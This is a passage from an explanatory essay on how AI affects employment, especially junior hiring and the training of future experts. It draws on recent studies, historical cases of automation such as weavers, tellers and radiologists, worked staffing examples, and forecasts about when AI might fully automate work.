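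Dismissals did not rise, and the firms' total technical staff did not measurably change. The average workforce was 8,000, so 16 fewer recruits a quarter is only 0.2 per cent of staff, too small a change for a study like Chen and Stratton's to detect. Coding assistants had not clearly raised the number of finished tasks in that study, so some firms may have cut junior hiring because of savings they expected but had not yet made.

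The Copilot study also partly supports the critics who blame over-hiring. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 per cent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon conclude that a general contraction explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. AI could therefore have reduced junior hiring but still account for less than half of the decline young developers experienced.

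### Senior posts up, junior posts down

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that, over five years, companies using AI increased their senior staff by 6.7 per cent and reduced their junior staff by 3 per cent. The figures come from *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which analysed 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. The study compared foreign branches of companies that adopted AI with similar branches of other companies, so the percentages are probably differences between the two groups, though the news report presents them as growth and decline in the AI-using companies' own staff.

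The news report's headline figures also emphasise junior losses more than the researchers do. Chandar and Klein Teeselink attribute the fall in the junior share of the workforce mainly to growth in senior employment. For example, a hypothetical firm with 30 juniors and 70 seniors would have about 29 juniors and 75 seniors after the reported changes. Its total employment would rise by nearly 4 per cent, while its junior share would fall from 30 to 28 per cent. About two-thirds of that fall would have happened even if the number of juniors had stayed at 30.

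In the Copilot study, by contrast, senior hiring stayed level and junior hiring fell. Chandar and Klein Teeselink cover all kinds of work and count employees rather than new hires, which may explain the difference. They also classify companies as adopters if their job advertisements mention generative AI, and such companies may be expanding in other ways. Juniors did worse than seniors in both studies.

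### Where future experts would come from

Junior work is useful to the employer today and also teaches the person who does it. A junior lawyer who checks contracts learns what a bad clause looks like. If the firm uses AI to check them instead, it saves a salary, but no junior lawyer gains that experience.

The firm has little reason to consider that loss, because most of what a junior learns is useful to other employers. As the economist Gary Becker explained in 1962, a firm that pays to train someone in a portable skill must raise that person's pay to match what rivals would offer, so it never recovers the cost. Trainees therefore have to pay for the training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. This works as long as their work is worth at least a wage they can live on.

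*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) examines how the whole economy changes when machines take over junior tasks. In its model, young people choose between earning more now and gaining experience that pays later. Suppose an ordinary job pays $40,000 a year throughout, while an expert career pays $30,000 in the first half of working life and $70,000 in the second. If people value later income half as much as present income, the expert career is worth 30 + 35 = 65 (in thousands of dollars) and the ordinary job 40 + 20 = 60, so they train as experts. If automation lowers junior pay to $20,000, the expert career is worth 55, and training is worthwhile only if experts earn more than $80,000.

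Asriyan and colleagues see the greatest danger in machines that are only slightly cheaper than a junior. Firms adopt them and save very little, but the economy later has fewer experts and ends up poorer. If a machine is much more productive than a junior, the gain makes up for the lost expertise and output rises.

So far, the payroll records show fewer junior jobs but little change in starting pay. In this example, junior pay falls instead, but a drop in junior jobs could reduce the supply of experts in the same way. Nobody can yet observe a shortage of experts caused by AI, because the people firms didn't hire in 2024 would have taken years to become senior.

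There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers used AI while learning an unfamiliar set of coding tools. On average they gained little speed, and they ended up worse at reading and correcting code without help, both of which code review requires. In another experiment, secondary-school pupils with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but without it they then scored lower than classmates who had never had it. A firm that keeps hiring juniors could therefore still produce fewer experts.

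The firms in the Copilot study recruited about 13 per cent fewer experienced software engineers from outside, but filled as many such posts from their own staff as before. Many of those internal candidates must once have been junior recruits, so the firms may already be relying on experience that they are no longer building up.

Firms may also need fewer experts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm in which juniors do the work that someone has turned into explicit procedures and seniors do the rest. As AI improves, juniors using AI can handle more of the work, so demand for seniors keeps falling while demand for juniors eventually starts to recover. Junior numbers return to their 2022 level under some assumptions, but not in the main version of the model. Having fewer experts would then be less of a problem, but those who remain would have even fewer difficult tasks to learn from.

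### How firms could keep training people

Employers can keep some work away from AI so that people learn by doing it. They can require beginners to handle a certain number of cases alone before they get access to AI, or to write down their own answer before they see the AI's, as Xiao Wenbo wants junior radiologists to do. Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before using AI, according to Singh and colleagues. These measures slow the work down, so a firm under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop them.

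Firms could also give beginners harder tasks sooner. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly varied whether the work was standardised or required judgement. Managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement. The vacancies were hypothetical, however, and beginners who skip simple tasks may not be ready for harder work.

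Competition for staff may give firms a reason to train that Becker's argument leaves out. In the model by Singh and colleagues, firms that pay similar salaries can attract workers by offering jobs that build valuable skills, but workers who are already fairly good respond most to these offers. A firm whose workers could not move would give the most practice to its weakest employees, because they have the most to learn. If workers can move easily, the firm may give the most practice to its stronger employees instead, which could make it harder for a beginner with little skill to get started.

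## What separates the cases, and whether the pattern extends to AI

Hiring of junior developers has fallen while senior developers have kept their jobs, so either side of the argument about John Henry could use software as an example. Older cases may help show whether the number of skilled developers will rise or fall. This table compares them with the newer ones.

| Occupation | Work the machine took | Demand | Expertise required | Number of workers afterwards | People already in the trade |
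|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock drillers | Striking and turning the drill | Faster tunnels, some reopened mines | Probably fell | Nobody counted drillers separately | Mostly untraced |
| British hand-loom weavers | Nearly all the weaving | Grew, but mills met it | Unknown | 240,000 in 1820, 3,000 in 1862 | Pay collapsed and few moved to mills |
| American mill weavers | Most movements of the loom, in stages | Outgrew productivity, then stalled | Rose with the number of looms | Mill jobs grew in the 19th century, then fell 95% from 1958 to 2011 | Pay lagged far behind output |
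| American shoemakers and similar craftsmen | Single operations, often after employers had divided the work | Grew | Fell sharply | Unknown for each trade | Untraced, with few routes into new office jobs |
| American telephone operators | Connecting local calls | Grew, then slowed in the 1930s | Rose somewhat | Higher in the late 1940s than in 1920, then fell | Fewer kept the job and many moved to lower-paid work |
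| American bank tellers to 2010 | Handing out cash | More branches | Changed little | Steady or rising | Mostly untraced |
| American bank tellers since 2010 | Most reasons to visit a branch | Fewer branches | Changed little | Full-time tellers down 45% | Untraced |
| American accounting clerks | Routine recording and checking | Probably close to satisfied | Rose | Down 31% from 1980 to 2018 | Turnover could have absorbed most of the fall |
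| American inventory clerks | Pricing, listing and checking | Probably grew | Fell | Nearly tripled on paper | Untraced |
| American accountants | Calculation | More forecasts | Stayed high | Up 18% in the 1990s | Untraced |
| American radiologists | Part of the reading of scans | Probably more scans | Stayed high | Up about 10% in ten years | Kept their jobs and earned more |
| American translators | Everyday texts | Grew, mostly without translators | Stayed high | Falling for five years | Pay fell behind |
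| Call-centre agents | Routine enquiries | Unknown | May be rising | Down 5% worldwide since 2023 | Those who moved often took lower pay |
| Software developers | Much of the writing of code | Too early to tell | Shifting towards review | No clear change yet | Mostly kept their jobs |

The last column has the most gaps, because a census counts the people in an occupation and rarely follows them out of it.

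Accountants and radiologists are the clearest examples of occupations that require long training and grew while machines took over part of their work. In both, the hardest tasks stayed with people, customers wanted much more of the product, and each extra forecast or scan still took some of a professional's time. Other occupations lacked one of these conditions. Factory owners gave shoemakers' tasks to people with less training. Firms wanted little more bookkeeping than they already had, so they employed fewer accounting clerks even as the job became harder. People had far more text translated than before, but most of it involved no translator.

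Several cases fit this explanation badly. Telephone operators lost their main task, yet there were more of them a generation later because long-distance calling and the use of private switchboards kept growing. Hand-loom weavers' pay fell by more than half before there were enough power looms to explain the drop. Radiologists may have kept their jobs partly because of payment rules rather than the difficulty of the work, and the number of accountants grew more slowly than the number of American managers and professionals in general. The fourteen cases in the table differ in so many ways that several rules could fit them, and nobody has tested this one on a new set of occupations.

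### Famous cases and convenient dates

These occupations are not a random sample. A trade becomes famous because something dramatic happened to it, as with the weavers, or because the result surprised people, as with the tellers. Suppose machines enter 100 trades, and employment doubles in ten, collapses in ten and barely changes in the other 80. A writer who collects memorable examples will find as many booms as collapses and may never notice the 80. Researchers also depend on records, which large employers are more likely to keep. We know how many yards of output a Lowell weaver lost while learning to run a third loom, but almost nothing about what village shoemakers did in the years after a factory opened nearby.

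A study's end date can reverse its result. Britain had 13 per cent more hand-loom weavers in 1820 than in 1813, although the number of factory weavers had more than tripled. Someone who stopped counting in 1820 would have concluded that the power loom was good for the hand trade. A history of bank tellers that ends in 2010 has the same problem. For software, the best study of firms ends in August 2026, when many of the firms had used agents for less than a year.

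How widely an occupation is defined can also affect whether a tool appears to raise or reduce the number of workers. Between 1831 and 1862 the number of British hand-loom weavers fell by 99 per cent, while employment in the cotton industry as a whole rose by 7 per cent. By Planet Money's figures, accounting clerks lost jobs, but clerks and accountants together gained 200,000. The wide definition suits a government that wants to know how many people will have work, but not a clerk with no degree, who may not qualify for the new accounting jobs.

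### A staffing example

Consider a software team of 100 people who spend 40 per cent of their time writing code. If new tools double their coding speed, the human time in each unit of output falls from 1 to

0.6 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8,

so productivity rises by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. With a constant elasticity of demand ε, the team then needs

100 × 1.25^(ε − 1)

people. That is 125 at an elasticity of 2, a rise of 25 per cent, and 89 at an elasticity of 0.5, a fall of about 11 per cent.

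The same calculation applies if the tools write all the code or go on to take over the remaining tasks. The last column of the table replaces the constant elasticity with one that starts at 2 and falls in proportion to the price, as in Bessen's example with an exponential distribution. If t is the human time per unit, the team needs 100 · t · e^(2(1 − t)) people.

| What AI does | Human time per unit | Staff at elasticity 2 | Staff at elasticity 0.5 | Staff if elasticity starts at 2 and falls |
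|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles coding speed | 0.8 | 125 | 89 | 119 |
| All the coding | 0.6 | 167 | 77 | 134 |
| All the coding and half the rest | 0.3 | 333 | 55 | 122 |
| All the coding and nine-tenths of the rest | 0.06 | 1,667 | 24 | 39 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a constant elasticity of 2, the team grows to 1,667 people when AI does nearly everything, then falls to zero when AI does everything. Real markets are unlikely to behave this way, because customers would run out of uses for the software first. In the last column, the team peaks at about 136 people, when AI has cut the human time in half, and starts shrinking well before AI can do the whole job.

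The historical argument for job growth relies on the upper rows of the table, where meeting extra demand still takes workers, as it did in the cotton mills. Bessen's formula does not cover the bottom row, and past cases of job growth give no reason to expect more jobs there.

The table also leaves out the cost of the tools, and even a modest cost can cancel the whole gain in jobs. If the tools double coding speed but add a tenth of the old unit cost to each unit, the price falls to 0.9 of its old level instead of 0.8. At an elasticity of 2, purchases rise by 23 per cent, each unit needs 20 per cent less labour, and the team ends up with 99 people rather than 125.

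### Displacement and new tasks

A team can also find work that was not on its original list. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect of automation lowers demand, while the reinstatement effect of new tasks raises it because people have a comparative advantage over machines in those tasks.

In an invented example, an industry pays for 100 equally expensive tasks and people do 70 of them, so wages take 70 per cent of its revenue. Machines take over ten of these tasks, and the share drops to 60 per cent. Revenue must then grow by 17 per cent to keep total pay where it was. If the industry also replaces five of its machine tasks with new ones that need people, the share recovers to 65 per cent, and revenue needs to grow by only 8 per cent. New tasks can therefore preserve jobs even where customers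 do not buy much more.

New tasks may not arrive quickly enough. In a study of American industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed slow employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

The Census Bureau's lists of job titles provide direct evidence of new work. Census staff use the lists, which contain about 30,000 titles, to classify people's descriptions of their own jobs, and the Bureau adds new titles as they appear in replies. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions. The Bureau added fingernail technicians in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018. Orville and Wilbur Wright told the 1900 census that they were bicycle merchants and the 1910 census that they were inventors of aeroplanes, but "airplane designer" was not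 added until 1950. Autor and colleagues estimate that most Americans now work in specialties that appeared after 1940.

The rest of the study suggests that machines do not replace the jobs they destroy. The researchers matched the text of American patents to occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled a description of the tasks workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles that describe what the occupation provides. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers.

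Occupations with more augmentation gained new titles and more workers, while automation reduced employment and brought no new titles. The two kinds of invention tend to affect the same occupations, which makes the contrast more convincing. To check that the inventions caused the changes in employment and not the reverse, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from twenty years earlier to predict later patents, and they found the same contrast. The new jobs came from inventions that gave people something more to sell, so forecasters cannot assume that automation by AI will bring new work.

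Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services, so an office clerk displaced after 1980 would have found fewer new openings at similar pay.

However, the claim that most of today's jobs did not exist in 1940 can overstate how much work has changed. A solar electrician, for example, is still an electrician. Autor and colleagues point out that much new work applies new expertise to an existing activity or expands a small niche into a larger business. A trade that splits into specialties gains job titles even if its members do much the same work as before.

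### Horses and tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that people would always find new tasks. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (1979), he used the replacement of farm horses by tractors to show that output per worker is an odd measure. If a district's annual harvest stays the same while its horses fall from 1,000 to 100, output per horse rises tenfold, although no horse pulls harder. Rising productivity may therefore be a sign that workers are being replaced.

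Three years later Leontief argued that the past was no longer a reliable guide. He said earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over mental work, first the simple kind and then the more complex (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). He limited the argument to workers who follow specific instructions (extract on the website Fabius Maximus, 2015). The argument now applies to more workers, because language models can do many tasks whose steps nobody could write out.

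Demand for horses also grew for much of the nineteenth century, because railways needed them to cart goods to and from stations. Tractors and lorries then took over the pulling, and farmers had no other use for horses, which they had valued mainly for their strength.

American employment kept growing for decades after Leontief wrote, so his horse analogy doesn't help predict when machines will displace workers. Unlike horses, people can also retrain, buy the things that machines make, and vote for laws that reserve some work for them. But the analogy does show that economic growth doesn't automatically lead to re-employment. People found new work because they could still do some things better or more cheaply than machines.

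### Why AI might break the pattern

A power loom could not stitch shoes, so when machines took over one trade, new tasks elsewhere needed people at first. A general-purpose AI model can attempt a new task as soon as somebody describes it. Code review, for example, became the bottleneck only after agents began to write more code, and most firms in Chen and Stratton's study have already adopted AI tools for it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' 2025 review reports some signs of new work for people. Demand for AI-specific tasks has risen on online freelancing sites, although demand for skills such as writing and translation has fallen by 20 to 50 per cent. The rise shows that AI can create work, but it does not show that people will continue to do that work.

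Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems compete for every vacancy. The AI systems cost 70 per cent of a human wage and apply for several jobs at a time. At a demand elasticity of 2, firms expanded from 250 positions to 312, but AI filled about a third of the total, and human unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. It rose by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by only 0.3 at an elasticity of 8. Bessen's formula would predict more human jobs in all three cases, because it assumes that people do whatever work remains. The exact figures mean little, since Fofanah invented the market's settings and held wages fixed. But the simulation illustrates how much more elastic demand must be if AI can also take the jobs that growth creates.

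AI also improves quickly, whereas accounting clerks had decades to adjust. The speed matters most to people who already have jobs. If a tenth of an occupation's workers leave each year, employers can halve it in about six and a half years without dismissing anyone. If they halve it in two years, only 19 of every 100 workers will have left on their own, and employers must dismiss another 31.

Earlier machines usually transformed a few industries at a time, so customers elsewhere still had wages to spend. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) examine what could happen when many firms automate at once. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and an AI can do the same work for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating the job. The worker recovers $30 a day from other sources, leaving a $70 loss of income. If the worker would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's own products,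 the industry loses $35 in sales. With five equal firms, the one that automated bears only $7 of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, so the firm continues until the extra difficulty costs $63 a task, which is the $70 saving minus the $7 in lost sales. If the five firms could act together, they would stop at $35, so each automates 1.8 times as much as would be best for them jointly.

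The logic is sound, but hardly anyone spends half their pay on one industry's products. A single software company would lose almost no sales this way. The argument becomes serious only if AI displaces people across much of the economy, and the size of the lost sales then depends on how much of the savings the owners spend. In the basic model, owners spend none of the savings on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they relax this assumption.

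### Why it might hold for longer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They do not want to preserve every such obstacle, and they ask how testing could become faster. If they are right, the slower pace would give workers time but would not protect them permanently.

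*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. The comparison fits American factories, where electric motors took decades to spread. Trials of generative AI also suggest that organisations are slow to make use of it. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, productivity rose by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled experiments and by 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, and the gains were generally lower still when researchers observed ordinary adoption. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. These results come from older models, so they are better evidence of the gap between tests and workplaces than of what AI can do in late 2026.

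A firm may also keep a person on a task that AI can do more cheaply. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, add the expected cost of errors, legal trouble and damage to reputation to the price of each worker or system. Suppose that a person does a task for $50 and an AI does it for $20, and that every mistake costs the firm $2,000. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the person in 0.4 per cent, the full costs are

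AI: 20 + 0.02 × 2,000 = $60

Person: 50 + 0.004 × 2,000 = $58

and the person keeps the task. If the AI's error rate falls to 1.5 per cent, its full cost drops to $50, and the firm has reason to hand over all of the work at once. Human judgement can therefore protect a job for years and then stop protecting it after a small improvement in the software. Demand for accountability may last longer, because patients and courts may want a person to answer for a decision however accurate the machine is. But one person can answer for a great many decisions.

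How long people keep the remaining tasks depends partly on whether AI's success at work a computer can check spreads to work a computer can't check. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on the two. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If that gap persists, AI could remain unable to do much of a professional's job, including finding out what a client needs and deciding which problem is worth solving.

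In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He starts from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Patel therefore expects AI to become very good at improving AI, and the improved systems to be better at everything else.

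Patel does not think that current models can replace most workers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that they are still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a famous mathematical problem can't do the job of Patel's video editor. The forecast depends on a future jump in ability, which Patel compares to all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year. Improvements made for one task have helped with others before. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, and it also worked for images. It is much less certain that AI can produce such improvements largely by itself.

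In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of such a runaway improvement within three years at 10 to 20 per cent. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that better software could keep the process going for long without more computing power or data. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50 per cent.

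Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, compared with Patel's 2030. Even on Erdil's estimate, there is an even chance that the bottom row of the staffing table will apply before someone who starts work at 22 in 2026 turns 37. Kapoor and colleagues argue that organisations might take years longer to act on what the technology can do. Still, someone choosing an occupation that takes ten years of training can't safely assume that demand will keep rewarding the tasks machines leave to people, as it did for accountants in the 1990s.
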